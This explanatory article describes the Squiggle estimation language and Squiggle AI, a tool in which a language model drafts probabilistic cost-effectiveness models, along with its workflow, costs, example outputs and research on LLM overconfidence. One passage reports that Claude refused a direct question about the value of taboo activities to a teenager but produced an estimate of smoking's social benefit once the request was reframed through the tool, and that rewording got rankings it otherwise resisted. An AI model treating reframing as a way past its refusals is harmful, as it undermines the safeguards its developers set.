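# Squiggle AI: using language models to draft probabilistic estimation models

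## Squiggle and the kind of estimate it is written for

Squiggle AI turns a question in plain English into a working estimation program. A language model writes the program in Squiggle, a small programming language for estimates. The tool then runs the program and sends any errors back to the model until the code works. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019, built both the language and the tool. QURI announced Squiggle AI on 3 January 2025 and stopped developing new software in June 2026, but it keeps its main websites running.

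### Rough estimates and their ranges

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer reached by splitting a quantity into parts that are easier to guess. The textbook example is the number of piano tuners in New York City. Few people could guess this directly, but many could guess the city's population, how common pianos are and how many pianos keep one tuner in work. With 8 million people, one piano for every 200 people and 1,000 pianos per tuner, the estimate is 40 tuners. QURI's essay *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* contrasts this kind of step-by-step estimate with that of a person who guesses 5 to 20 because it sounds right. Either answer may be wrong, but only the step-by-step estimate lets a critic who thinks pianos are rarer change that figure and see how the total changes.

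Charities and their funders use the same method to compare ways of spending money. A cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good, or how much money, an action yields per unit of cost. Analysts often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that costs $3,000 and gives a patient four more years at three quarters of full health yields three QALYs, at $1,000 each.

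Most of the inputs to such a calculation are guesses. Writing each one as a probability distribution instead of a single number shows how uncertain it is, because a distribution shows how likely each possible value is. Few people can write down a whole distribution from intuition, so estimators usually start with a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Estimators are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, which means their 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. If the intervals contain it only six times in ten, the estimator is overconfident and the intervals are too narrow, which later calculations don't correct.

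Multiplying the low ends of several ranges gives a figure that is too low, and multiplying the high ends gives one that is too high, because the guesses are unlikely to all be off in the same direction at once. Monte Carlo simulation avoids both mistakes. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the answer from those values, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the answers approximates the distribution of the result.

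### What the language does

Squiggle makes that procedure short to write. The expression `1 to 4` creates a distribution from a 90% interval. *Dist*, the reference page for Squiggle's distributions, defines `to` as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at the lower number and its 95th at the upper. `5 to 10` already has this meaning in QURI's *Squiggle Overview (2020)*.

A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. It is always positive, most of its probability lies toward the lower end of the range, and a long tail stretches upward. For an interval from a to b, the formulas are:

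- median = √(a × b)
- σ = ln(b / a) / 3.29, where σ measures the spread on the logarithmic scale and 3.29 is the width of a bell curve's 90% interval in standard deviations
- mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

For `1 to 4`, the median is 2, below the range's midpoint of 2.5. The spread σ is 0.42, and the long upper tail raises the mean to about 2.19.

This suits prices, populations and hours of work, which cannot fall below zero and which people tend to misjudge by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. But Squiggle rejects `to` with a bound of zero or less, so an estimator who thinks a policy might do harm has to choose another shape, such as a normal distribution defined by its 5th and 95th percentiles, `normal({p5: -10, p95: 10})`. Squiggle does accept `0.5 to 0.9` for the proportion of people who finish a course, but the resulting distribution has a little over 1% of its probability above 1,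 which would mean that more people finished than started. A beta distribution is safer for proportions because it stays between 0 and 1.

Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers in Squiggle act on whole distributions. By default, Squiggle represents each distribution as 1,000 random samples, a number the user can change, and calculates with those. The 2020 version relied more on exact formulas, which gave smoother curves, and users can still request a formula-based distribution by name. The `mixture` function combines several distributions, with a weight for each, to model cases where very different outcomes are possible. For instance, a project can have a 30% chance of achieving nothing and a 70% chance of a result within a stated range.

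Users can also define functions. For example, a function might take a number of years and return a distribution for a city's population after that time. Squiggle plots the results as a chart whose uncertainty widens with time. Users can add notes to any variable to record where a number came from or what it measures. Squiggle runs in a web browser. Squiggle Hub, QURI's website for writing, running and sharing Squiggle models, shows code on the left, charts on the right, and each note beside its variable. Squiggle AI runs on the same site.

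### A worked program

One question QURI published with the tool is how cost-effective it is for a 10-person nonprofit to subscribe to Slack Pro, a paid plan of the workplace messaging service Slack. QURI reports that the main assumption in the language model's program was that a searchable chat history would save each user 1 to 4 hours a month. The estimated return was roughly ten times the cost. QURI's summary gives neither the price nor the value of an hour, so the short program below supplies both. It uses the $8.75 a month that Slack charges per active user on monthly billing and a purely illustrative $40 an hour, which happens to reproduce a return near ten.

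```
users = 10
hoursSaved = 1 to 4     // per user per month
valueOfHour = 40        // dollars, illustrative
pricePerUser = 8.75     // dollars per user per month

monthlyBenefit = users * hoursSaved * valueOfHour
monthlyCost = users * pricePerUser

monthlyBenefit / monthlyCost
```

The first four lines set the inputs, and only `hoursSaved` is uncertain. Squiggle draws 1,000 values for the hours, most of them between 1 and 4, and uses each one to calculate the later lines. A draw of 2 hours gives a benefit of 10 × 2 × $40 = $800 a month against a cost of $87.50, a return of 9.1. A draw of 3.5 hours gives a return of 16. The number of users cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't affect the return. The last line has no name, so Squiggle shows its value as the program's result: a distribution with a mean of about 10 and a 90% interval from 4.6 to 18.3. Because the samples are random, the mean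 shifts by a few tenths from one run to the next.

Small changes to the inputs show how much of the answer hangs on each.

| Change to the program | Median return | Mean return | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($40 an hour, $8.75 a user) | 9.1 | 10.0 | 4.6 to 18.3 |
| Annual billing, $7.25 a user per month | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.5 to 22.1 |
| An hour is worth `20 to 80` dollars | 9.1 | 10.9 | 3.4 to 24.4 |
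| 30% chance that the plan saves no time | 7.2 | 7.0 | 0 to 17.0 |

When the hourly value is also uncertain, multiplying end points gives too wide a range. Someone working by hand might combine 1 hour with $20 and 4 hours with $80, and report a return between 2.3 and 36.6. The simulation gives a narrower range, 3.4 to 24.4, because a low hourly value and a small time saving seldom coincide when the two are independent.

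The last row of the table matters more for anyone deciding whether to buy. At $40 an hour, the subscription pays for itself once each user saves 13 minutes a month, and under `1 to 4` the chance of saving less than that is below one in ten million. That is too confident for an estimate about office software, and it results entirely from the interval, which doesn't allow for a team that never searches its old messages. Using a `mixture` that includes this possibility cuts the mean return by 30%.

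Changing the distributions would also not account for Slack's offer to nonprofits. Slack gives the Pro plan free to approved nonprofits with 250 or fewer members, though it excludes several kinds of organisation, including schools, hospitals and religious bodies. A 10-person charity that qualifies would pay nothing, so calculating its return would mean dividing by zero. The sensible question would then be whether the application is worth an afternoon of someone's time.

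### What Squiggle leaves out

A Squiggle program runs in one direction, from assumptions to a result. Suppose the nonprofit buys the plan and surveys its ten users after a month, and most report saving about half an hour. Bayesian inference is the standard method for combining such data with an earlier belief. It starts from a prior distribution, here `1 to 4`, weighs each possible value by how well it accounts for the survey answers, and produces a revised distribution. According to *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, Squiggle does not support this. The user has to look at the survey, decide what to believe now, and type in a new interval.

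Stan and PyMC are built for that kind of work. Stan is a statistical language, and PyMC is a Python library. In both, the user describes how the data might have arisen, and the software computes which values of the unknown quantities fit the data best and how uncertain those values remain. They handle large datasets and run sizeable models much faster than Squiggle does. Squiggle is better when there is little or no data to fit and the estimator mainly wants to write down their beliefs in a form others can read. Small models start almost instantly in the browser, with nothing to install. The documentation also warns that Squiggle has a small ecosystem and probably has mathematical bugs, and Gooen's team has advised people to check critical numbers with other software.

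It is debatable whether that advantage justifies a separate language. A reader of the Squiggle AI announcement argued that PyMC models in a modern interactive notebook could be just as visual, would be only somewhat clumsier for simple chains of guesses, and could be extended much further. Gooen replied that new tools often fade after a few years, that QURI had shaped Squiggle's interface around this sort of estimate, and that most of the work behind Squiggle AI would carry over to another language if one proved better. With the last point, Gooen concedes that Squiggle, though convenient for the tool, may not be necessary.

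Guesstimate, a spreadsheet-like website that QURI also maintains, is much more similar to Squiggle, which took its `to` notation from it. A Guesstimate model consists of cells, each containing a number, a range such as `1 to 4`, or a formula that refers to other cells by two-letter names. The site runs a Monte Carlo simulation across all the cells. According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, users can choose whether a range is treated as a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. A uniform range covers every possible value, while a normal or lognormal range is a 90% interval. Squiggle's `to` doesn't let users choose the type of distribution.

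QURI acknowledges in its documentation that Guesstimate is easier to use than Squiggle for small models and for people who do not program. Guesstimate becomes unwieldy as models grow. Squiggle's plain text scales better because an author can write a function once and apply it to fifty cases, compare two versions line by line, or paste the whole model into a message. Plain text is also what language models read and write.

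### Why QURI turned to language models

Using Squiggle still meant writing code, which put off many of the people QURI most wanted to help. Its intended users were organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and in the neighbouring rationalist community. Both rely heavily on Fermi estimates and cost-effectiveness analyses. QURI found from its experience with Squiggle and Guesstimate that even highly skilled experts in a subject frequently struggled with basic programming and often made errors in their models. It published no count of those errors, so the claim rests on its team's judgment after years of watching people use its software.

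The claim is still plausible. If the author of the Slack program had entered the yearly price but left the benefit per month, the mean return would have dropped from 10 to about 0.8, making a clear bargain look like a loss. Squiggle would have run the program without an error message. Knowing a lot about charities doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

QURI thought language models were well placed to take over the drafting. Fermi estimates tend to follow simple patterns and draw on widely shared assumptions, both of which a language model can pick up from its training text. Cost-effectiveness analyses also reuse components, such as the value of an hour or the cost of a year's salary, across very different decisions. Asking a language model for an answer directly would have been simpler, and QURI acknowledges in its essay on modelling that this often gives surprisingly good estimates without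 any code. A program takes longer and costs more, so it is only worthwhile if it is more accurate or lets the user inspect and change the assumptions. QURI's first experiments with Claude and ChatGPT on their own did not produce good enough programs, partly because the models had seen so little Squiggle, so QURI spent the next few months building a system around the language model to compensate.

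## How Squiggle AI turns a question into a working program

QURI had that system working by autumn 2024. In its essay on modelling published on 28 October 2024, QURI described Squiggle AI as its recent focus and listed an earlier post about it. In the January announcement, *Introducing Squiggle AI*, Gooen (2025) explained how the tool then worked, what it cost to run and where it tended to fail.

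### What the user supplies

To prevent abuse, QURI requires users to have a Squiggle Hub account, but they don't need to know any Squiggle. A workflow is one complete run from the user's request to a finished model, and Squiggle AI offers two kinds. "Create" starts from a request in plain English, such as the Slack question. "Improve" starts from existing Squiggle code, which the language model repairs or changes as the user asks. Gooen suggests drafting with "Create" and then using "Improve" on the most promising drafts.

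The request can be a single sentence, but Squiggle AI does not search the web, so the language model can draw only on its training and what the user types in. If a user asks about Slack Pro without giving the price, the program will use either a price from the training data, which may be out of date, or a guess. Gooen therefore advises users to include the key figures, the outputs they want and any unusual considerations. Gooen also recommends gathering facts first with a search assistant such as Perplexity, and checking forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold for predictions.

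A fuller version of the Slack request might say that the charity has ten staff, the plan costs $8.75 per user per month, and the team rarely looks up old messages. It might also ask for the chance that nobody uses the search at all, which would prompt the language model to consider the case that a plain `1 to 4` leaves out. Squiggle Hub keeps the results private unless the user shares them, but QURI's team can read them to diagnose problems, so a charity should be careful about pasting in an unpublished budget.

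The user also sets in the form how many times to run two optional stages, one that checks the numbers and one that improves the documentation. After the user clicks "Start Workflow", the page shows each stage as it happens, then displays the finished code and its results beside the form. A separate page lists every step with a shortened version of the messages between the tool and the language model, so a user can see which error led to which change. Clicking the button again runs the same request again, and Gooen recommends making two to four versions because their results often differ widely.

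### The four stages

Gooen describes the tool as a state machine, meaning it is always in one of a few defined stages and moves between them by fixed rules. The language model gets different instructions at each stage. It writes or edits the program, and ordinary software runs it.

The first stage, generation, happens once. The language model writes a complete first draft from the user's request and tries to follow QURI's style guide. It also writes some tests, which are lines of code that check whether a result is in the expected range. In the Slack program, a test might check that the monthly cost for ten users is under $200.

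In the next stage, bug fixing, the software runs the draft, and if Squiggle reports an error, the language model tries to correct it. Some errors, such as a missing bracket, prevent Squiggle from reading the program, while others, such as a range whose lower bound is zero, appear only when the program runs. This stage repeats until the program runs without errors.

In the third stage, updating estimates, the language model looks at the results and changes the program if a test has failed or a number looks suspicious. The fourth stage, documentation, brings the program closer to the style guide. Most changes at this stage add notes to variables or explain the estimation model as a whole, but some reorganise the code or adjust variables. At launch, Gooen considered the documentation decent, with gaps in plots and diagrams.

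Either of these later stages can break a program that worked before, so the tool returns to bug fixing whenever that happens. A "Create" workflow therefore looks roughly like this:

```
program = generate(request)
program = fix_until_it_runs(program)

repeat numeric_steps times:
    program = update_estimates(program, results)
    program = fix_until_it_runs(program)

repeat documentation_steps times:
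    program = document(program)
    program = fix_until_it_runs(program)

fix_until_it_runs(program):
    while the program gives an error:
        program = fix(program, error)
    return program
```

The user sets `numeric_steps` and `documentation_steps`, and either can be zero. Gooen recommends zero for both at first, which gives a quick, cheap draft but skips the stage that checks its numbers. In QURI's informal testing, more numeric and documentation steps improved the results up to a point, so a user could make several rough drafts and run the extra steps on the best one.

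Some mistakes are hard to catch even with that stage switched on. The program in the earlier example divides a monthly benefit by a yearly price and reports a return of about 0.8. Bug fixing doesn't change it because it runs. Updating estimates will catch the mistake if a test covers the monthly cost, or if the language model flags the result as odd. But the model that made the mistake also wrote the tests, and 0.8 is a quite believable return for office software, so it is much harder to recognize as a mistake than 800,000 would be.

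### Why the language model needs so much help

Language models were trained on very little Squiggle code, so they tended to use features from other languages when writing it. For example, a model might write a JavaScript-style `for` loop, which Squiggle doesn't have.

QURI's main remedy was to put the documentation in the prompt. At launch, the tool gave the language model about 20,000 tokens of information about Squiggle. A token is a fragment of text, and 20,000 of them make about 15,000 words of ordinary English. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the tool has to send this information each time. Prompt caching makes that affordable because the company running the model stores its processed version of the unchanging text and charges less for reusing it.

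Squiggle AI launched using Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million tokens of input and a tenth of that for reading cached text. At those prices, the 20,000 tokens of documentation cost 6 cents without caching and 0.6 cents with it. Gooen put the typical cost of a whole call at about 2 cents, so without caching the documentation alone would have cost about three times that.

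QURI had been working on compact documentation for some months before the launch. *LLM prompt changes* (2024), a 30 August update to QURI's public code, includes a script that collects Squiggle's formal grammar, guides and list of functions into one text file. For each function, the script lists the name, input and output types, a description and examples. The update replaced a bulkier format, and the three files it changed shrank by about 3,000 lines in total.

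The same update revised a general prompt for writing Squiggle. The prompt describes Squiggle as much simpler than JavaScript and includes the instruction "Don't try using language primitives/constructs you don't see below". Constructs in the documentation are also allowed, but anything that appears in neither the prompt nor the documentation is likely to fail. This rule addresses the `for` loop problem. Another rule forbids the language model from shortening its answer with an ellipsis, because a program with lines left out won't run.

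An earlier version of the prompt also included an instruction for the language model to run its code "even if you are pretty sure it worked", but the update deleted that line. Squiggle AI doesn't need such an instruction because its software runs every draft.

Gooen found that language models tended not to follow large parts of very long prompts, so QURI wrote a separate prompt for each of the four stages. A prompt for fixing a missing bracket, for example, doesn't need to include advice on how to annotate variables. Splitting the work into stages also got around a limit on how much code a single call could write or change, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet often returned no more than about 200 lines at a time.

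Much of the remaining work was listing the mistakes that language models made in Squiggle and how to fix each one. QURI put most of these into the prompts. For some common errors, it also added checks in ordinary code, including regular expressions, which are patterns for finding specific text. These checks use almost no compute and catch the same mistake every time, whereas a language model may not follow a warning in its prompt.

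QURI did not measure how much each part contributed. It had no formal system for evaluating the tool at launch, partly because such systems are complex and expensive to run, and Gooen wrote that QURI would do more evaluation if it had the time and money. The evidence for using separate prompts is therefore what the developers noticed over several months of building. QURI's *Squiggle* repository contains the code for Squiggle Hub and the language under the MIT licence, so anyone can inspect, copy and change it.

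### Cost, speed and stalls at launch

The launch figures all describe the tool running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Measure | Figure in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cost of one call to the language model | $0.01 to $0.04 |
| Cost of a full workflow | $0.10 to $0.35 |
| Time for one call | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Time for most workflows | 20 seconds to 3 minutes |
| Length of a typical program | 100 to 200 lines |

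Each call cost about 2 cents. The cheapest of these workflows made around five calls and the most expensive around seventeen. Some of those calls went to repairs that a better-known language would not have needed. Gooen acknowledged that Squiggle, as a young language, usually takes more troubleshooting than established ones.

QURI paid for these calls. In the months before the announcement, 30 people outside its team ran 168 workflows, which would have cost between $17 and $59 altogether at the launch prices. The cost was small at this scale, but workflows frequently stalled because the shared account had reached Anthropic's rate limit or run out of credit, and the user then had to start again. Gooen suggested that anyone planning 20 or more runs use their own Anthropic key, which would charge the calls to their own account and reduce the load on QURI's.

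Complex requests often failed or needed several attempts even when the service was working. Squiggle AI could usually handle a long list of considerations, but it had trouble with considerations that called for difficult functions. A charity could probably get a usable first draft of the costs and benefits of a new office, but a model that traced how staff numbers, rent and donations affect one another over ten years would be more likely to fail. For larger problems, Gooen advised splitting the work into parts of 100 to 200 lines each.

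If a workflow ends with errors, Squiggle Hub shows the last failing version. The user can pass that code to "Improve" or start a new workflow, which is often easier given the low prices.

### Later language models

QURI changed the language model at least twice after the launch, first to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In limited experiments, QURI found that this model could write programs of roughly 500 lines, up from about 200. The earlier limit on length therefore came largely from the language model, and QURI could raise it without redesigning Squiggle.

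The second upgrade replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from xAI. It came no earlier than October 2025, when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5. QURI reported that code generation improved meaningfully in its first tests.

These changes make the launch figures a poor guide to later costs and speeds. A 500-line program requires more output than a 200-line one, and a better language model may need fewer repairs. Longer programs also give the user more to check. Even when the limit was 200 lines, Gooen described making complex models understandable as a significant challenge, especially for readers who don't program. Because the user receives the model after two minutes instead of spending hours writing it, they have to work out what is in it from the code, the notes and the charts.

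### What a successful run guarantees

A successful workflow guarantees only that the program runs. Squiggle can detect a missing bracket or an impossible range, but it can't check whether an hour of staff time is worth $40 or whether the program has left out the main cost. A repair that gets the code to run can also make the estimate worse.

Suppose the language model drafts the Slack program with `hoursSaved = 0 to 4`, to allow for people who never search their old messages. Squiggle rejects the zero, and the tool prompts the language model to fix the error. The easiest fix is to replace zero with a small positive number. Squiggle accepts any positive number below 4, but the choice has a large effect on the answer. The figures below keep the other inputs from the original program.

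| Repaired line | Median return | Mean return | Chance that the plan pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hoursSaved = 0.5 to 4` | 6.5 | 7.9 | over 99% |
| `hoursSaved = 0.1 to 4` | 2.9 | 5.4 | 83% |
| `hoursSaved = 0.01 to 4` | 0.9 | 4.8 | 48% |

All three programs run, so any of them would pass the bug-fixing step. The first makes the subscription look like an almost certain bargain, and the last makes it slightly more likely than not to lose money. None of them includes the original idea that some people might save no time. Including it requires a `mixture`, which changes the structure of the model rather than one number.

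A user who sees only the finished program could easily assume that `0.01 to 4` reflects a considered judgment about office habits. The page listing the workflow's steps would show that the lower bound came from an error message, as long as the user checks it before Squiggle Hub clears its older logs.

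## What the generated models say and how far to trust them

With the January announcement, QURI published a set of unedited programs that Squiggle AI had written, on subjects from vaccines to bubble tea. QURI typically picked each one from two or three generations, which makes the tool look a little better than it is. If one run in three produced a good model, the best of three runs would be good about 70% of the time.

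### Two conclusions with room for error

One example compares giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that funds insecticide-treated bed nets, with spending it on restoring Notre Dame cathedral. The core calculation is 12 lines long and weighs the nets' health benefits against the cathedral's tourism benefits. QURI reports 8 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) for AMF and 9,000 for Notre Dame. That works out to about $125 per QALY for AMF and about $111,000 for the restoration.

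AMF would still be almost nine times as cost-effective as the cathedral even if the program had overstated the benefit of the nets tenfold and understated that of the cathedral tenfold. The program's list of benefits is easier to dispute than its numbers, because it leaves out the value some readers may place on the cathedral as heritage or as a place of worship. Those benefits would need to be worth nearly 8 million QALYs for the cathedral to match AMF.

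The second case came from a reader of the discussion site LessWrong, who asked about EU Directive 2019/904, which requires caps to stay attached to plastic bottles. Gooen ran the request twice as written and twice more with background facts from Perplexity. Both programs with the added facts estimated a cost of roughly €5.1 billion and a gain of around 30 to 3,000 QALYs, and used a value of about €50,000 to €150,000 per QALY. The top of both ranges, 3,000 QALYs at €150,000 each, comes to €0.45 billion, less than a tenth of the cost. At €150,000 per QALY, the rule would need to yield 34,000 QALYs for its benefits to match its cost.

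Gooen thought this reasonable as a first pass but found the QALY figure the most suspect part. It was a direct guess instead of being built up from smaller estimates, and its range looked far too narrow if it was meant to include sea life. The reader's request probably contributed to the problem, because it named protecting sea life as a purpose of the rule but asked for the QALYs that consumers would gain or lose, which leave out any effect on animals. The calculation supports the narrow conclusion that attached caps are a poor way to spend money on human health, but improving human health was not the reason for the rule.

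### Ranges that depend on the request

Staff of ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on preparing for global catastrophes, used Squiggle AI to compare two ways of keeping essential workers safe in an extreme pandemic. One was to stockpile reusable respirators. The other was to research and plan measures, such as germicidal ultraviolet light, better ventilation and on-site housing, that could be scaled up once the outbreak began. One of the staff, Denkenberger, posted the results and the full prompt as an entry to the contest that Gooen (2025) announced in *$300 Fermi Model Competition*. Planning came out 34 times as cost-effective as stockpiling, with a range of 8.5 to 140. Counting only philanthropic money raised the figure to 47, with a range of 23 to 100.

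The ALLFED team supplied no numbers and judged the generated ones reasonably sensible. As an example, Denkenberger cited an outside figure of $20 billion for an adequate US stockpile, which is at the top of the program's range of $4 billion to $20 billion.

But the prompt did include a rule to count only money spent before the pandemic, on the grounds that plenty would be available afterwards. Almost all stockpiling costs come before an outbreak, while the lamps, filters and housing in the planning option are paid for later. Suppose a stockpile costs $10 billion, planning costs $200 million and leads to $10 billion of spending during the pandemic, and both protect workers equally well. Under ALLFED's rule, planning is 50 times as cost-effective. If all the money is counted, the two are about equally cost-effective. The rule may well suit a donor deciding what to fund today, but the range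 of 8.5 to 140 doesn't reflect any doubt about the rule, because every sample follows it.

The philanthropic version also had to account for how far donors could redirect government budgets. The top of its range is only about 4 times the bottom, compared with 16 times in the first version, even though an extra unknown would normally widen a range.

QURI's oddest example estimates the value of taboo activities to a teenager. Claude usually refused such questions when asked directly, but the Squiggle AI program put the social capital a teenager gains from smoking at $500 to $2,000 a year. QURI called this clearly overconfident and published it to show that the tool would make unconventional assumptions. The figure covers only one benefit, not the overall value of smoking, but it implies almost no chance that smoking reduces a teenager's social capital. If the range were written as `500 to 2000`,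 it would imply no chance at all, because that notation excludes values below zero.

Gooen also found that Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but would immediately estimate the impact of each and rank them. Rewording the question gets an answer without giving the model any more information.

### A person steering the tool

Another contest entry came from a user who already knew Squiggle. The pseudonymous niplav (2025) wanted to estimate how many person-years of AI research had been done since 1956. niplav wrote a first version by hand, which gave 380,000 to 6.3 million, and asked Claude for improvements. niplav then gave Squiggle AI the program and some suggestions, with instructions to add separate growth rates for the "AI winters", two periods when the field stagnated, and to narrow the uncertainty in the number of researchers in the early years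 and near the present. The revised program gave about 150,000 to 5.4 million person-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

The code follows the instructions on the surface, and it is readable enough to check. Working through it by hand turns up several faults:

- The new uncertainty term is far too small to matter. For 2025 it adds a standard deviation of 0.14 to a growth multiplier of about 3,400, so nearly all the width of the result comes from the growth rates.
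- One test expects fewer researchers in 1975 than in 1973, but the program's own growth rates imply about 15% more.
- The formula for 1994 to 2011 leaves out the second AI winter. The typical number of researchers jumps by 87% between 1993 and 1994 and falls by a third between 2011 and 2012, although the program's notes describe the transitions as smooth.
- The written summary takes the two ends of the initial headcount from different variables, so it gives a range of about "42 to 12" researchers.

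Leaving out the winter adds only a few percent to the total, because most of the research-years come after 2012. The headline range therefore still holds, but anyone using the same program to look up the number of researchers in 2005 would get a figure about two thirds too high. The code runs despite these faults, and a user who could write Squiggle unaided missed all of them.

### What early users reported

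Formal evaluation was expensive for QURI, and cost-effectiveness estimates seldom have a known right answer to compare with. QURI's evidence at launch was about speed and preference. Gooen, the tool's main user, needed 10 to 30 minutes to make a model instead of 2 to 3 hours, and often found the unedited output informative enough for a quick check. That saves at least three quarters of the time, but Gooen helped design the tool and could spot a bad line quickly. A newcomer may save more time writing the model but will need longer to check it.

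About 20 people attended QURI's three workshops, and they strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code themselves. The 30 outside users averaged between five and six workflows each. If they followed QURI's advice to run every question two to four times, they asked only one to three questions each on average.

Comments on the announcement were mixed, and they don't show whether the estimates were accurate. One researcher was using the tool for cost-effectiveness estimates on zakat, the charitable giving that Islam requires. A LessWrong reader who tried to recreate some risk plots got most of what they wanted, but found the process slower and more frustrating than having Claude make the plots directly. Gooen replied that Squiggle AI suits fairly specific uses, mainly cost-effectiveness models without much functional complexity.

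### The cost of narrow intervals

QURI told users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions, and to adjust the models heavily to reflect their own views. The outputs often left out important considerations and were often highly overconfident, even though some of the prompts warned the language model about overconfidence.

Overconfidence in the inputs carries straight through to the answer. Many cost-effectiveness models are largely products of lognormal quantities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For independent inputs, the spreads on the logarithmic scale combine as

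σ(total) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

If every true spread is k times the stated one, the total is also k times too narrow, however many inputs there are. A stated 90% interval reaches 1.645 stated standard deviations either side of the middle, which is only 1.645/k true ones. Even if every median is right, the interval holds the truth less often than it should:

| True spread relative to the stated one | How often a "90%" interval holds the truth |
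|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 1.5 times | 73% |
| 2 times | 59% |
| 3 times | 42% |

Doubling the spread of `1 to 4` hours in the Slack example gives `0.5 to 8`. The median stays at 2 hours, but the mean rises by about 30%, and the chance that the plan fails to pay for itself rises from under one in ten million to about one in 230. A user who only wants to know whether to subscribe can ignore the change, but an error of that size in the tail could change the conclusion of someone estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

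Widening the inputs doesn't help with a missing consideration, such as Slack's free plan for nonprofits.

### How well language models know what they don't know

Several research groups have asked language models questions directly and measured how often the models' intervals contained the right answer. These groups didn't test Squiggle AI, but a language model also generates the ranges in a Squiggle AI program unless the user supplies them.

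In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) gave small, cheap language models 500 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and asked for intervals at several confidence levels. A typical question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%, so asking for more confidence barely changed how often they did. They suggest that a language model draws on only part of its own distribution each time and neglects the tails.

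*OpenEstimate* (2025), by Renda, Ross and colleagues, tested the task closest to writing Squiggle inputs, because it asked for whole distributions. Six language models chose normal, lognormal or beta distributions for 178 statistics on salaries, company finance and health. Most of the statistics were too specific to look up, such as the average funding of a narrow class of companies. The estimates were about as informative as five data points drawn from the real population. The models were overconfident on finance and health but underconfident on salaries, so no single correction would suit every subject. Changing the prompt, the method of eliciting estimates or the reasoning effort made no important difference.

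Later studies used stronger models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven language models. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave eleven models access to a news archive and asked for 1,000 numerical forecasts. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company. Most models' ranges contained the true value over 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but under 65% of the time when it was above 100,000, as many cost-effectiveness inputs are. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) ran three models 30 times each on eight estimation tasks. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, tested GPT-6 Astra and other models on estimating causal effects from data, but only a few dozen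 of its questions asked for intervals.

| Study | Models | Stated confidence | Intervals that held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven models | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Brenne and Meske | Three models, averaged over tasks | 90% | 54% to 74% |
| *CausalDS* | GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 46% |

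The tasks differ too much to support a ranking, but every figure is below the stated confidence. The most useful results for Squiggle AI concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the language models QURI later adopted. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 68% of the time in Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test, and 66% of the time on average across Brenne and Meske's eight tasks. If the only problem were that the intervals are too narrow, their spreads would need to be about 1.7 times as large. A user could correct for that by changing `1 to 4` to roughly `0.6 to 6.5`. This correction is crude because some intervals are centered in the wrong place.

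A more careful remedy is conformal prediction, which Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues both tested. It compares a model's intervals with a set of known answers, finds how much wider they should have been, and widens new intervals to match. This brought coverage close to the target in both studies. But it requires known answers to similar questions, which are seldom available for cost-effectiveness estimates.

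Adding facts from a search may help less than expected. In a preliminary experiment by Hobor and colleagues, web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The language models chose their own searches, and nobody had published exact answers to the questions. A user who pastes in a known figure, such as the actual price of Slack Pro, is in a much better position.

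### What repeated runs can show

QURI recommends generating two to four versions of a model, and any disagreement between them is informative. In QURI's most-tested example, a bubble tea shop in Berkeley, California, the models "usually" showed an expected loss once they allowed for the risk of failure, so someone who generated only one version might have seen a profit.

Agreement is much weaker evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open models. They measured errors in powers of ten and split them into parts. When someone averages N runs, the expected squared error is

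μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of the error that all its runs share on a given question, and B is the variance between runs. Only the last term shrinks with more runs. The shared part made up a median of 91% of the variance, so averaging four runs would remove about 7% of it and no number of runs could remove more than about 9%. In practice, averaging 30 runs cut the typical error by a median of 1.7%.

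Those were small models giving single answers. Squiggle AI writes a new program each time, with different parts and omissions, so its runs may vary more and averaging them may help more. But the two bottle-cap programs that agreed on €5.1 billion came from the same language model and pasted facts, so their agreement adds little support for that figure.

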